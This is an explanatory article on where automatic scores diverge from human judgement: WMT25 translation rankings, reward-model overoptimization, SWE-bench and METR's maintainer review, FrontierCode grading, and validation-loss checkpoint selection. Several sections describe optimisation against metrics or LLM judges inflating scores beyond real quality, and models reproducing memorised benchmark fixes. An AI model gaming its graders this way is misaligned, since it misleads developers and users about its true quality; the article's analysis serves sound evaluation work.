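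For English to Korean and Japanese to Chinese, professional translators used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). They also marked errors and their severity, and assigned each error to a category such as mistranslation or grammar, but they gave no overall score. The score is instead the sum of the errors, generally −1 for each minor error and −5 for each major one. A paragraph with two minor errors and one major error scores −7, and one with no errors scores 0.

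The organisers chose difficult source texts, and for the ESA evaluation they kept the half of the test set on which the systems' translations differed most. This avoids paying people to grade nearly identical translations, but probably makes the gaps between systems larger than on ordinary text.

The human evaluation was also more careful in some languages than in others. Professional translators annotated Estonian, while a paid online crowd of bilingual speakers annotated six languages, including Russian and Egyptian Arabic. When all of a language's annotators scored the same translations, the correlation between their scores ranged from 0.17 for Maasai to 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic. A second annotation of some Serbian translations changed the standing of several systems.

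### What AutoRank's choice would have cost

The table leaves out the human translations. AutoRank's first choice is Gemini 2.5 Pro for Bhojpuri and Shy-hunyuan-MT everywhere else.

| Language pair | Annotators' first choice | Its human score | Human score of AutoRank's first choice | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Egyptian Arabic | GPT-4.1 | 77.0 | 3.2 | 73.8 |
| English to Icelandic | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.6 | 63.2 | 14.4 |
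| English to Estonian | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.8 | 70.3 | 8.5 |
| English to Japanese | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.8 | 79.9 | 5.9 |
| English to Maasai | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.8 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Czech to German | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.7 | 87.2 | 3.5 |
| English to Russian | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.4 | 80.2 | 3.2 |
| English to Serbian | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.2 | 92.2 | 2.0 |
| English to Ukrainian | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.3 | 88.4 | 1.9 |
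| English to Czech | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.7 | 87.1 | 1.6 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.9 | 91.8 | 1.1 |
| English to Italian | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.4 | 78.7 | 0.7 |
| English to Chinese | Algharb | 88.4 | 88.2 | 0.2 |
| English to Bhojpuri | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.9 | 94.9 | 0 |
| Japanese to Chinese (MQM) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | −4.4 | −6.1 | 1.7 |
| English to Korean (MQM) | Shy-hunyuan-MT | −2.5 | −2.5 | 0 |

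AutoRank's top system matches the human evaluators' in only 2 of the 16 pairs. Over the 14 pairs scored with ESA, the median selection regret is 2.6 points out of 100, so a developer who relied on AutoRank would have lost fairly little in a typical language. The loss is serious in Icelandic, and in Egyptian Arabic AutoRank's top system is useless for the purpose.

Chance explains few of the 14 top-choice reversals. The organisers compared human scores for each pair of systems, and the annotators' favourite scored significantly higher than Shy-hunyuan-MT in 13 of the 14 cases, all but Italian. Even the 0.2-point difference in Chinese is significant because the comparison is paired, though it is so small that it hardly matters. The regrets are probably a little too large, because the winner's curse also inflates the favourite's human score.

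The 14 disagreements in the table all involve the same system, Shy-hunyuan-MT, so they should not be read as separate failures of automatic evaluation. If it is removed from the published rankings, the automatic and human rankings have the same leader in 8 of the 16 language pairs. In six of the other eight, the new automatic leader is Wenyiil, CommandA-WMT or In2x. According to the organisers' list of methods, all three used minimum Bayes risk decoding (MBR), in which a system generates several translations and keeps the one closest on average to the others, usually as measured by an automatic metric. The August paper had warned that AutoRank might favour systems that select their output this way. But Algharb also used MBR, and the annotators ranked it first in Chinese.

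In Icelandic, agreement and regret were both high. AutoRank and the annotators put 139 of the 152 untied pairs of systems in the same order, an agreement of 91%. Only three of the 13 reversed pairs involve Shy-hunyuan-MT, but those three put it above Gemini, which the annotators scored 14.4 points higher. English to Czech had a lower agreement of 80%, but a regret of only 1.6.

A weak judge may have contributed to the large regret in Icelandic. Cohere did not optimise Command A for Icelandic or Estonian, the two languages with the largest regrets after Egyptian Arabic. The annotators ranked the Icelandic human translation above every machine translation, but Command A, as a judge, scored it 15 points lower than GPT-4.1 did.

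### The wrong kind of Arabic

The organisers asked for translations into Egyptian Arabic, the spoken language of Egypt, but systems tended to produce Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language of the Arab world. The two differ considerably. The organisers say quality-estimation metrics would probably fail to detect this error, because these metrics generally have no information about which language the translation should be in.

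The human annotators seem to have rejected translations in the wrong variety of Arabic outright. Nine systems scored between 29 and 77, and the other nine scored below 4. Shy-hunyuan-MT was in the lower group with a score of 3.2, but many Egyptians could probably have read its Arabic. A developer who wanted a formal translation would have lost much less than 73.8 points.

AutoRank put only 60 of the 150 untied pairs of systems (40%) in the annotators' order, which is worse than chance. The individual metrics in the August paper show why. CometKiwi-XL gave all nine systems in the lower group a higher score than seven of the nine in the upper group. The two exceptions, CommandA-WMT and UvA-MT, had the lowest human scores in the upper group. So CometKiwi-XL gave systems lower scores for writing the dialect the annotators wanted. The most likely reason is that human ratings of Arabic translation,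 which such metrics learn from, are mostly for Modern Standard Arabic.

The organisers had checked for a cruder kind of wrong-language output by giving CometKiwi-XL the untranslated source text in place of a translation. The source text scored 0.23, against 0.55 for the human references. This check would reassure a developer that the metric catches output in the wrong language, but it would miss a failure to distinguish between two varieties of the same language.

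The instructions for the LLM judges did name the target language, and the judges did better. Averaging only their two scores would have ranked Gemini first for Egyptian Arabic. The annotators gave Gemini 60.6, so the regret would have been 16.4 instead of 73.8. But the judges still gave Shy-hunyuan-MT 75 and 76 out of 100, so they also mostly failed to detect the problem.

AutoRank's errors could also affect which systems were shortlisted for human evaluation. In Egyptian Arabic, the annotators ranked Command A second with 74.0, but AutoRank ranked it 15th. It was the last system to make the shortlist without one of the places reserved for small open models. The larger version of Cohere's Aya Expanse missed the shortlist by 0.1, and 18 other systems also received no human scores. Because AutoRank ordered systems so poorly in this language, some of the excluded systems may have been better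 than most of those the annotators saw.

### Models before and after adaptation

Shy-hunyuan-MT differs from Gemini in size, data, training and nearly everything else, so it is fairer to compare a model with an adapted version of itself. Command A and CommandA-WMT are such a pair, and both have human scores in eight language pairs. The organisers ran Command A with the same plain instructions they gave every general-purpose model. CommandA-WMT is the same 111-billion-parameter model after further training on preferences between translations, including synthetic data. It also uses a reasoning step and MBR when translating.

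| Language pair | Command A, human | CommandA-WMT, human | Command A, AutoRank | CommandA-WMT, AutoRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Czech | 76.4 | 82.6 | 8.8 | 3.6 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 86.4 | 88.7 | 4.6 | 1.3 |
| English to Ukrainian | 84.0 | 86.3 | 7.4 | 3.9 |
| English to Italian | 73.2 | 75.5 | 8.4 | 2.6 |
| English to Maasai | 1.3 | 1.5 | 7.9 | 6.4 |
| English to Korean (MQM) | −4.7 | −4.3 | 6.0 | 2.9 |
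| Czech to German | 86.8 | 85.6 | 4.8 | 2.1 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 74.0 | 34.6 | 8.6 | 4.1 |

AutoRank scores the adapted version higher in all eight language pairs. Annotators also prefer it in six, though only the first three of those differences in the table are significant. They significantly prefer the original for Czech-to-German and for Egyptian Arabic. The adaptation seems to have produced a real improvement in most languages, but in Egyptian Arabic the human score fell by more than half while the automatic score improved.

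If a developer had to release one of the two models for all languages, the choice would depend on whether the average score includes Arabic. Across the seven language pairs scored with ESA, Command A averages 68.9 and CommandA-WMT 65.0. Without Arabic, CommandA-WMT leads by 70.0 to 68.0.

Another example is Laniqo, a translation system that adds further training, minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding and selection by quality-estimation metrics to the 9-billion-parameter EuroLLM. In English to Italian, Laniqo has a much better AutoRank than EuroLLM-9B (7.6 against 15.2, where lower is better) but a significantly lower human score (53.4 against 56.6). The organisers thought their plain instructions might put EuroLLM at a disadvantage, so the true drop in human score may be larger. In English to Czech, Laniqo had the second-highest XCOMET-XL score of all the systems, but annotators ranked it 17th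 of 19.

These comparisons use the same underlying model, but each adaptation changed several things at once, so they can't show whether the training, the selection of outputs or the added data caused the damage.

### Was training on the metrics the cause?

Kocmi and colleagues suggest that Shy-hunyuan-MT's automatic lead "may be due to" its training method, GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, a grader scores them, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. According to the organisers, the graders were XCOMET-XXL and GEMBA with DeepSeek V3 as the judge. AutoRank used closely related metrics, namely XCOMET-XL, which is a smaller version of XCOMET-XXL, and GEMBA with two other judges.

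If this explanation is right, the lead should be largest on the metrics most like the training signal. The August paper gives the five scores separately. Here they are for two language pairs, with Shy-hunyuan-MT next to the system that the annotators put first:

| Metric (higher is better) | Czech: Shy-hunyuan-MT | Czech: Gemini 2.5 Pro | Egyptian Arabic: Shy-hunyuan-MT | Egyptian Arabic: GPT-4.1 |
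|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCOMET-XL | 0.639 | 0.574 | 0.388 | 0.265 |
| CometKiwi-XL | 0.658 | 0.633 | 0.658 | 0.534 |
| MetricX-24-Hybrid-XL | −5.5 | −6.2 | −5.7 | −7.8 |
| GEMBA-ESA with GPT-4.1 | 89.4 | 91.5 | 75.0 | 84.1 |
| GEMBA-ESA with Command A | 83.7 | 83.8 | 76.3 | 78.4 |

The whole lead comes from the three trained metrics, and both LLM judges agree with the annotators. This partly supports the explanation, because XCOMET was in the training signal and learned metrics tend to agree with one another, so training on one could raise all three scores. Agreement among the metrics also means that AutoRank's five scores gave it much less protection than five independent ones would have. But GEMBA was reportedly in the training signal too, and Shy-hunyuan-MT has no lead on it. What a model learns from one LLM judge may not carry over to another.

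Another possible explanation is that small models make errors of meaning that people and large language models detect but trained metrics miss. This would produce the same split without any training on metrics. The Italian results count against this as a full explanation, because Gemma 3 12B, another small model, had nearly the same human score as Laniqo but an AutoRank of 15.5, about twice as far down the scale.

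Bhojpuri and Maasai were ranked only with chrF++, which is unlike anything in the reported training signal, so they should be a useful check, but their results conflict. In Bhojpuri, Shy-hunyuan-MT fell to 21st on AutoRank, and the annotators gave it 1.7, the lowest score of any system they saw. In Maasai, it ranked first on AutoRank. However, no system scored even 10 out of 100 in Maasai, and some wrote Swahili instead, so that ranking may mostly compare failed translations.

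The organisers' paper is also inconsistent about how Shy-hunyuan-MT was trained. Its list of systems describes the training as fine-tuning on examples followed by preference tuning, although it uses a separate label, reinforcement learning, for other systems. Other systems that trained on metrics or used them to select outputs also tended to rank lower with annotators than with AutoRank, which makes the explanation more plausible, and on balance it is likely. Confirming it would require training a second copy of Shy-hunyuan-MT in the same way but without the metrics as reward, and having annotators score both.

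Even if the explanation is right, the training may well have improved the translations, though by less than it improved the scores. In the language pairs where AutoRank ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT first, the annotators' median rank for it was fourth. They scored it above GPT-4.1 in Chinese, Russian and Czech, and it was the best of the small open systems in ten language pairs. These are very good results for a 7-billion-parameter model.

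### When a rising score stops helping

Selecting outputs by a metric can raise their scores more than their quality. Suppose a system generates many candidate translations of a text, and the candidates' metric scores and true quality are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$. If the developer keeps a candidate whose score is $k$ standard deviations above average, its expected quality is only $\rho k$ standard deviations above average. At $\rho = 0.5$, half of the apparent gain is real. This resembles the winner's curse, but the excess comes from the metric's consistent mistakes rather than luck, so testing on new text with the same metric would not remove it.

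In this model, quality never falls as long as $\rho$ is positive. Quality can fall only if training pushes the AI model towards outputs where a higher score goes with lower quality. This is more likely under heavy optimisation, because the AI model moves away from the ordinary outputs on which the metric's developers fitted and tested it. For CometKiwi-XL, higher scores went with lower quality in Egyptian Arabic.

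Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the full rise and fall in 2022, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They studied reward models, which are networks trained to predict human preferences and then used as the score in reinforcement learning. Asking people to judge every output would have cost too much, so a large reward model played the part of the true standard, and smaller ones trained on its labels were the imperfect proxies. As the researchers optimised a language model against a proxy, the proxy's score kept rising, while the true score rose, levelled off and then fell. When they simply picked the best of several samples, the true score followed

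$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the selected outputs have moved from the model's original ones. The constant $\alpha$ is the rate of improvement at the start, and $\beta$ is the rate at which the proxy's faults eat into it. The true score is highest at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning the form was $d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$, which also rises and then falls. Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more data, allowed more real improvement before the decline.

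This experiment is good evidence for the shape of the curve, but weaker evidence for where the peak lies for human readers, because the "true" score came from a model. The WMT25 results don't show where the peak lies either, because they include each system at only one point in its training. A developer could roughly locate the peak by having annotators score several checkpoints from the same run and noting where their scores stop rising. That checkpoint is a better one to release than the last, even if the automatic score keeps improving after it.

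### The metrics in 2026

The trained metrics now do badly at choosing among translations by strong systems. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, tested them on WMT25 data, using about 200 paragraphs each for English to Chinese and English to Russian. For each paragraph, they took eight translations by different systems and compared the metrics' rankings with the ESA scores. Kendall's tau was between −0.03 and 0.09 for every version of CometKiwi and MetricX. For Chinese, the metrics ranked the best translation first in 14% to 18% of cases, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

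LLM judges that compared the translations two at a time did better, with a tau of up to 0.23 in Chinese and 0.31 in Russian. The weak results in Chinese may be partly due to the human scores, since annotators' scores for the shared Chinese translations had a correlation of only 0.23.

A tau near zero matters a lot to a team that uses such a metric to select its output. Under the model above, if $\rho$ is close to zero, picking the highest-scoring translation raises the score but leaves quality about the same.

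Other results suggest that the trained metrics have lost ground. Lavie and colleagues found that three simple baselines beat trained metrics at scoring individual paragraphs in 2025, which had not happened in recent years and which they called surprising. One of the baselines was chrF, a version of chrF++ that counts only characters. For ranking whole systems, Tencent's Hunyuan team, in *Hy-MT3* (2026), quotes soft pairwise accuracy figures from the WMT26 metrics task. Soft pairwise accuracy is a form of pairwise agreement that accounts for how certain the order of two systems is under each evaluation.

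| Metric | Soft pairwise accuracy, WMT26 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash as a judge | 0.924 |
| chrF | 0.890 |
| COMET-22 | 0.862 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 0.822 |
| CometKiwi-22 | 0.724 |

XCOMET-XXL, the metric that reportedly trained Shy-hunyuan-MT, comes well below a simple count of shared characters.

One explanation is that high scores on trained metrics have become less informative because so many systems now train on these metrics or use them to select outputs; few developers would bother to optimise chrF. But the test texts have also changed. They are now harder and consist of whole paragraphs, while most evidence that these metrics are reliable comes from single sentences. Computing the agreement between metrics and human evaluation separately for systems that used the metrics and systems that didn't would help tell these explanations apart.

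The WMT26 figures are averages over many systems, so they don't show whether a system tuned to its graders again came first in the automatic ranking but not with the annotators. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) ranks the systems from that round with a metric called FACET. Human translations made by correcting a machine's draft have an average rank of 1.3, the best of any entry, while those written from scratch average 13.3. The paper suggests that FACET may reward polish, but a metric that favoured machine-like wording could give the same result. The paper leaves that question to the human evaluation, which WMT redesigned for 2026. The middling rank of the translations written from scratch isn't necessarily an error, since annotators at WMT25 put human translations in the top group in only six of 15 language pairs.

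Teams have begun to optimise for LLM judges instead. For WMT26, Wu and colleagues had Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 each translate every text eight times, asking each time for an improvement on the last attempt. Gemini 3.5 Flash then compared the candidates in pairs, in both orders, and the one with the most wins became the entry. Using the better grader this way is sensible, but a later version of the same judge, Gemini 3.6 Flash, produced the ranking of WMT26 systems closest to the human one. If Gemini 3.6 Flash were used for the automatic ranking, an entry selected by its predecessor would probably have an unearned advantage, much as Shy-hunyuan-MT seems to have had with XCOMET.

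## What automated tests of code leave out

An automatic score can mislead even if no developer has trained a model to raise it, because it may cover only part of what makes an output good. Unit tests are a clear case. They usually check a program's behaviour more reliably than a metric can judge a translation. But a project's maintainers, who decide which changes go into its code, also want a change to be readable, follow the project's conventions and leave everything else working.

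For about a year and a half, until February 2026, the standard benchmark of this kind was SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 problems come from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem is a real issue that a human developer fixed. The model sees a description of the issue and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. It solves the problem if the tests that failed because of the issue now pass and the tests of existing behaviour still pass.

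### METR's maintainer study

*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) is a study by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change, and merging it means accepting it into the project. Four maintainers of three of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for 95 of the issues. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. The other 31 had failed, and METR used them to check whether the tests reject good code.

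The maintainers worked on GitHub as they normally would. They accepted each change or requested revisions, and gave their main reason. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted 68% of them. METR divided every model's merge rate by 68%, so an adjusted rate of 100% means the maintainers accepted the model's changes as often as the human ones.

METR did not tell the maintainers who or what had written a change, although the maintainers could sometimes have guessed. Hiding this was important because code reviewers surveyed for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) were less willing to accept AI-generated changes without further explanation, even when the changes had passed the project's automatic checks. For changes that only reorganise code, 146 respondents rated the AI version lower than the human one and 21 rated it higher.

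On average, the merge rate was 34.9 percentage points below the test pass rate, or 24.2 points after the adjustment, with a standard error of 2.7. These gaps imply that about 58% of the models' changes passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. METR says roughly half of the passing changes would not be merged.

The gap between test scores and merge rates is well supported. It appeared in all three projects, and it was about as large when METR also counted changes that maintainers considered at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. The 68% baseline is uncertain because it rests on only 47 changes, and METR's margins of error don't include that uncertainty. But even if the true figure were 54%, two standard errors lower, the gap would still be about 16 points. The evidence that the gap is growing is much weaker. Merge rates rose 9.6 points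 a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5, and most of that difference disappears if the analysis includes only models that were the best available when they were released.

### Why the maintainers said no

The maintainers rejected changes that had passed the tests for being badly written or ignoring the project's standards, for breaking other code, or for not fixing the issue. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors. So the tests missed some functional errors they are supposed to catch, as well as qualities they were never meant to measure.

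Simon Ritter of the software company Azul, interviewed for LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026), suggested that many of the complaints about quality are matters of the maintainer's opinion. Some probably are. But if the aim is to write code that a particular project will accept, its maintainers' opinions are part of the requirement. Ritter's objection also doesn't apply to changes that left the bug in place.

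A more serious limitation is that the models had no chance to revise their first attempt. A human contributor would usually fix the problems raised in review and resubmit the change. METR therefore doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do, and thinks better prompting could remove many of the faults. The conditions were also unrealistic because the maintainers had none of their usual automatic checks, the issues were old, and METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests. That last instruction favoured the models. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the size of the gap may differ for models from late 2026.

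### Did the order of the models change?

METR's claim is about the level of the scores, not the order of the models, but the figures for each model in its appendix are weak evidence that the order changes too. Besides counting passes, METR estimated each model's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it would take a person) at which a fitted curve gives the model a 50% chance of success.

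| Model | Changes that passed the tests | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 min | 8 min |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 min | 4 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 min | 2 min |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is first in both rankings, but the order of the three models below it is reversed. METR also describes GPT-5 as substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models, so the maintainers may well have preferred Opus 4 to GPT-5.

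The sample is too small to establish this. On the tests, GPT-5 leads Opus 4 by one change out of about 95, or roughly one percentage point. The standard error of that difference is about five points, by the rule of thumb for models that answer the same questions, so the tests don't reliably rank the two. If maintainers accepted about 40% of each model's passing changes, they would merge around 24 from each. One model would then need a lead of eight or nine merged changes to be two standard errors ahead.

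The time horizons are weaker evidence than the counts. The benchmark gives task lengths only in broad ranges, such as 15 minutes to an hour, and METR had to extend the curves beyond most of the data to reach horizons of two or four minutes. METR draws a firm conclusion only about how much the tests overstate the horizons. At most, the study shows that GPT-5 and Opus 4 tied on the tests and that Opus 4 may have done better with the maintainers.

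A reanalysis of the merge rates also suggests that they barely separate the models. Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?* left out one model at a time and predicted its merge rate from the others. A flat line had a smaller squared error than METR's rising line, 0.0100 against 0.0129. The author concludes that the models' programming had not improved for over a year, but five noisy data points can't support that, because a real improvement of several percentage points a year could easily look flat in so small a sample.

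The comparison also depends on the harness, the software that lets a model read files and run commands. METR used a single harness for all five models. On a different benchmark, the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* found that GPT-5 scored 25 points higher in OpenAI's Codex harness than in a plain command-line one. A developer choosing between GPT-5 and Opus 4 would need to test each in the harness users will have.

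### When an omitted quality reverses an order

If an automatic score leaves out something that matters, its order can still be right. Suppose that the careful score of a model is the sum of what the automatic score measures, $a$, and what it omits, $u$. If model A leads on the automatic score, the careful evaluation reverses the order only when

$$u(B) - u(A) > a(A) - a(B) > 0$$

For human evaluators to rank B above A, B has to be better on the omitted quality by more than A is better on the tested one. If both models lack the omitted quality equally, human evaluation gives both lower scores than the tests do but ranks them in the same order.

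For code, multiplication describes the relationship better than addition. If maintainers would reject any change that fails the tests, a model's merge rate is its pass rate $p$ times the share $q$ of its passing changes that maintainers accept. B then overtakes A when

$$\frac{q_B}{q_A} > \frac{p_A}{p_B}$$

The table shows the acceptance rate each other model would need to tie with Claude Sonnet 4.5 if the maintainers accepted 40% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's passing changes.

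| Model | Changes that passed the tests | Acceptance rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61 | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 42% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 49% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 84% |

Almost any difference in code quality could reorder the top three models, but to move up, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would need a higher acceptance rate than the human-written changes had. LeadDev reports that maintainers rejected between half and two-thirds of the passing changes, depending on the model, so the highest acceptance rate was about 1.5 times the lowest, although some of that spread is chance. That is enough to reverse the order of any two of the four newer models if the one with fewer passes has the better code, but not to lift Claude 3.5 Sonnet above any of them.

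The study also found that test scores and merge rates improved at different times. Opus 4 passed the tests on nine more issues than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but METR saw minimal improvement in merges because many of the additional passing changes were rejected for poor quality. Sonnet 4.5 passed on only three more issues than Opus 4, and its improvement was mostly in quality.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

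Tests can also reward qualities that users don't need. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, which it had helped create in 2024. At least six of its engineers had reviewed each of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems.

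In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation. One problem calls for a tool to read Python's type hints, and the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions. A model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. One original fix had dealt with three issues, but the benchmark's description covered only one.

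Even if every problem outside the audit is sound, the flawed problems make up about 16% of the benchmark. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* had earlier estimated an error rate of 5% to 10%. METR had assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests. In its check, the tests had wrongly rejected good code on only 1 of 27 issues. But METR did not choose those issues at random, and OpenAI looked specifically at problems that a strong model kept failing. Correcting for wrongly rejected code would raise both merge rates and test scores, so it would probably not remove the gap METR found between their levels.

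Flawed tests distort a ranking most when some models have seen the answers. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible from the description alone. In its written reasoning for one of them, GPT-5.2 mentioned a parameter that a later version of the software had introduced and that the tests required. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the rise in the best score over the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. A model whose training data included more of the fixes could therefore outrank one that is better at programming.

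OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement and later withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, engineers judged 249 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks to be broken, and AI agents supervised by humans found 200. Some of the tests were too strict, as before. The engineers also found that the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks was tests that covered too little, so incomplete fixes could pass. METR's maintainers found the same fault in some of the changes they rejected.

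*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) argues that every leaderboard should publish its audit results, the hidden requirements in its tests, checks for leaked answers, and a second score that excludes broken tasks. The second score would be especially useful for choosing a model, because if two models change places on it, the broken tasks were partly responsible for their original order.

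### Putting code quality into the score

Some developers have gone beyond repairing the tests and tried to grade the qualities that tests leave out. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, did this with a benchmark called FrontierCode. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, for which more than 20 open-source maintainers built 150 tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. For every task, they wrote down the conditions a change had to meet.

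Some of these conditions are blockers, meaning faults that would make a maintainer refuse the change. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise its score is a weighted total of all the conditions it meets, including minor ones such as readability. The grading combines several methods:

- Ordinary tests check the behaviour of the code. If a valid solution uses different names from the reference, a language model adapts the tests to fit it.
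- The model's own tests run on the original, unfixed code, where they should fail. A test that passes there has not captured the problem.
- Scope checks limit which files the model may touch and how many lines it may change.
- An LLM judge compares the change with written criteria for quality.

The maintainers also wrote deliberately bad solutions to try to cheat their own criteria, and unusual but valid ones to see whether the grader would reject them.

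One task asks for a new function to print all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line of a long warning and the old method for the remaining lines. The output was the same as if it had used the function throughout, so the code would pass an ordinary test of behaviour. But if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line would go to the new place. The maintainer had specified that this flaw must be fixed before the code could be merged.

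Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, keeps most of this method but has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. It puts more weight on thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the request mentions only one place. All eight models Cognition compares scored lower on it than on version 1.1, but by very different amounts.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop in points |
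|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

The two versions put 24 of the 28 pairs of models (86%) in the same order and put the same model first. Three of the four reversals involve SWE-2, which falls from third to sixth. SWE-2 led the next three models by at most three points on version 1.1 and then lost more points than any of them, which fits the condition for a reversal. But it trails Muse Wonder by only 0.4 points on version 2.0, which could easily be chance. The tasks changed along with the criteria, so the stricter grading may not have caused the reversals.

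### Whether FrontierCode agrees with maintainers

Cognition's evidence that the grading works is about individual changes rather than the ranking of models. Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode misjudged 81% fewer solutions than other leading benchmarks, and conclude that its scores are "the most accurate ranking currently available". The lower error rate doesn't establish this, because a grader whose few errors mostly favour one model can rank two models less accurately than a grader that makes more errors but treats both alike.

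Cognition could check this directly with a study like METR's. Maintainers who had not written the criteria would review changes from several models without knowing which model wrote each one, and Cognition would compare their ranking of the models with FrontierCode's. Lu and colleagues report no such comparison. Because maintainers worked on the criteria, FrontierCode is probably closer to their judgement than unit tests are, but it is unknown how often it would pick the same model as they would.

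Cognition also runs each model at several levels of reasoning effort and reports the best result, so a model with more effort settings has more chances to get a lucky score. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that the benchmark averages five runs, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since every run uses the same tasks.

### What these graders still miss

FrontierCode's criteria are written before the model writes its code, so they may miss a new kind of fault that a maintainer reading the change could notice. The LLM judge may also misjudge quality, and if developers train models against similar judges, scores could rise faster than quality, as probably happened with translation metrics at WMT25. Cognition keeps its tasks private, which prevents models from memorising the answers but not from learning general habits that such a judge scores highly.

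FrontierCode, like METR's study, grades a finished change, but real contributors revise their changes after review. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a finding that projects merge most changes written with Claude Code, but merge nearly half only after a person has revised them. A model that makes more mistakes at first but corrects them well could save a maintainer more time than one with a better first attempt.

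Real merge decisions include this revision, but they are a poor way to rank models. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests by AI agents on GitHub. Projects merged 83% of those from OpenAI's Codex, 59% from Claude Code and 43% from Copilot, but the agents worked on different tasks in different projects. *Merged, Not Measured* cites other research in which most AI-generated pull requests received no human review. It also cites a 2014 study of human contributors, in which an author's connections to a project raised the chance of acceptance more than including tests did. So a high merge rate may mean that an agent's users gave it easy work in their own projects.

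Even careful reviewers must decide whether to merge code before anyone knows how well it will last. *Merged, Not Measured* cites a study of 1,210 merged bug fixes by AI agents, which found that a merge is weak evidence of the code's quality afterwards. A developer could measure some of this by asking other programmers to extend code from each model some months later, without telling them which model wrote it, and recording how long the work takes and how many new bugs appear.

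## Choosing among checkpoints of one training run

Neighbouring checkpoints of one training run are about as similar as two candidates can be. The combined automatic score reversed only one pair among the seven X-Intelligence models, but those models came from different training methods. Two late checkpoints of the same run may be only a few hundred steps apart, and with differences this small, chance will often reverse a pair. A human comparison large enough to settle the order may cost more than the difference is worth, so developers tend to choose checkpoints by automatic rules, the most common of which doesn't grade the model's answers.

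### Validation loss

Before training, the developer sets aside some of the data as a validation set. Each checkpoint reads this held-out text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token. Validation loss is the average penalty for giving a low probability to the token that actually came next:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

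Here $T$ is the number of tokens. Perplexity is $e^L$, the same information on another scale. A perplexity of 5 means that the checkpoint was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

In fine-tuning, a model usually passes several times over a fairly small set of examples. The loss on those examples keeps falling as the model memorises them, but validation loss typically falls for a while and then rises, because memorising doesn't help with new text. The default is to keep the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. Nobody has to write prompts or grade answers, and validation loss is less noisy than a score on a few hundred questions because every token adds a measurement.

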